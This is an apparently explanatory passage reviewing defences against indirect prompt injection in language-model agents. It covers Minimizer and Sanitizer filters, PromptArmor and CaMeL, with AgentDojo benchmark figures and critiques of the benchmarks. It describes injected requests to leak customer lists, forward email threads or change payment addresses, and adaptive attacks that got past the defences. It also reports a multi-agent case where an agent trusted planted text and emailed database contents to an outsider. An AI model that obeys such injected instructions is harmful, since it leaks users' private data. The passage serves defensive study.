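*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes two language-model filters placed between an agent and its tools. Before a call, the Minimizer removes private or unnecessary data from what the agent sends to the tool. If an injected agent tries to include a customer list in a weather request, for example, the Minimizer should remove the list. After the call, the Sanitizer receives the user's request and the tool's output, and rewrites the whole output without any suspected injection. PromptArmor instead locates the suspected passage and deletes it.

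The table shows their results on AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o. The detector in the second row comes with the benchmark. The last row gives published figures for CaMeL, a design that separates planning from outside data.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| AgentDojo's detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
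| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack, but it lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by about nine percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly and attributed only two of them to the Sanitizer and the rest to the agent's own mistakes. Adding the Minimizer did not improve security in this test, and it lowered task completion by another 16 points because it sometimes removed details that the tool needed.

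Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim of perfect security on four benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded with the Sanitizer. The researchers attribute these successes to attacker tools whose operations look harmless.

They also criticise the benchmarks. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent can't finish even if it ignores the attack. Some of its scoring rules also fail an agent that completed the task but sent one message too many. Correcting these faults raised an undefended agent's task completion under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, so other studies that use AgentDojo probably exaggerate how much attacks disrupt an agent's work. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent chose them. Without that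 step, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

The researchers' main criticism is that the attacks are too weak, so they built a test that starts with AgentDojo's attacks, tries more deceptive ones if those fail, and finally has a language model revise its attempts based on information about the defence. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the attack success rate rose to 30.0% against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor. The researchers designed the attacks and were comparing their own defence with a rival's, so the gap may not hold elsewhere. But the zero in the table clearly depended on the static attacks.

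### CaMeL: planning without reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the agent's work between two language models rather than trying to recognise injections (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and extracts information from it, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, stores the extracted information as labelled values, and makes the tool calls.

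In the earlier example of the budget emails and the meeting, the plan might be to fetch the thread, have the quarantined model summarise it and extract a suitable time, and then create a calendar event. An injected request to forward the thread can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading the emails.

The attacker can still influence the extracted values. A planted sentence could change the meeting time, distort the summary, or, in a payment task, supply a false address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these labels before every tool call. For example, a policy can block private data from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted email, but it can't verify that a summary is accurate.

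The separation can also fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL, without additional policies. The first two agents correctly treated an instruction planted in a database as data. The coordinating agent then included the text in its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the database's data to an outsider. The fault resembles OpenClaw's mislabelled group chats. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

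Agents protected by CaMeL complete many fewer tasks. In a comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, CaMeL completed 53.6% of AgentDojo tasks, about 29 points below the undefended agent. They used CaMeL's published figure because they couldn't fully reproduce its results, so the two figures may come from slightly different conditions. Part of the loss is probably inherent in the design. If a user asks an agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, the privileged model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the list. Better planning may recover some of the rest, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss with their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones.
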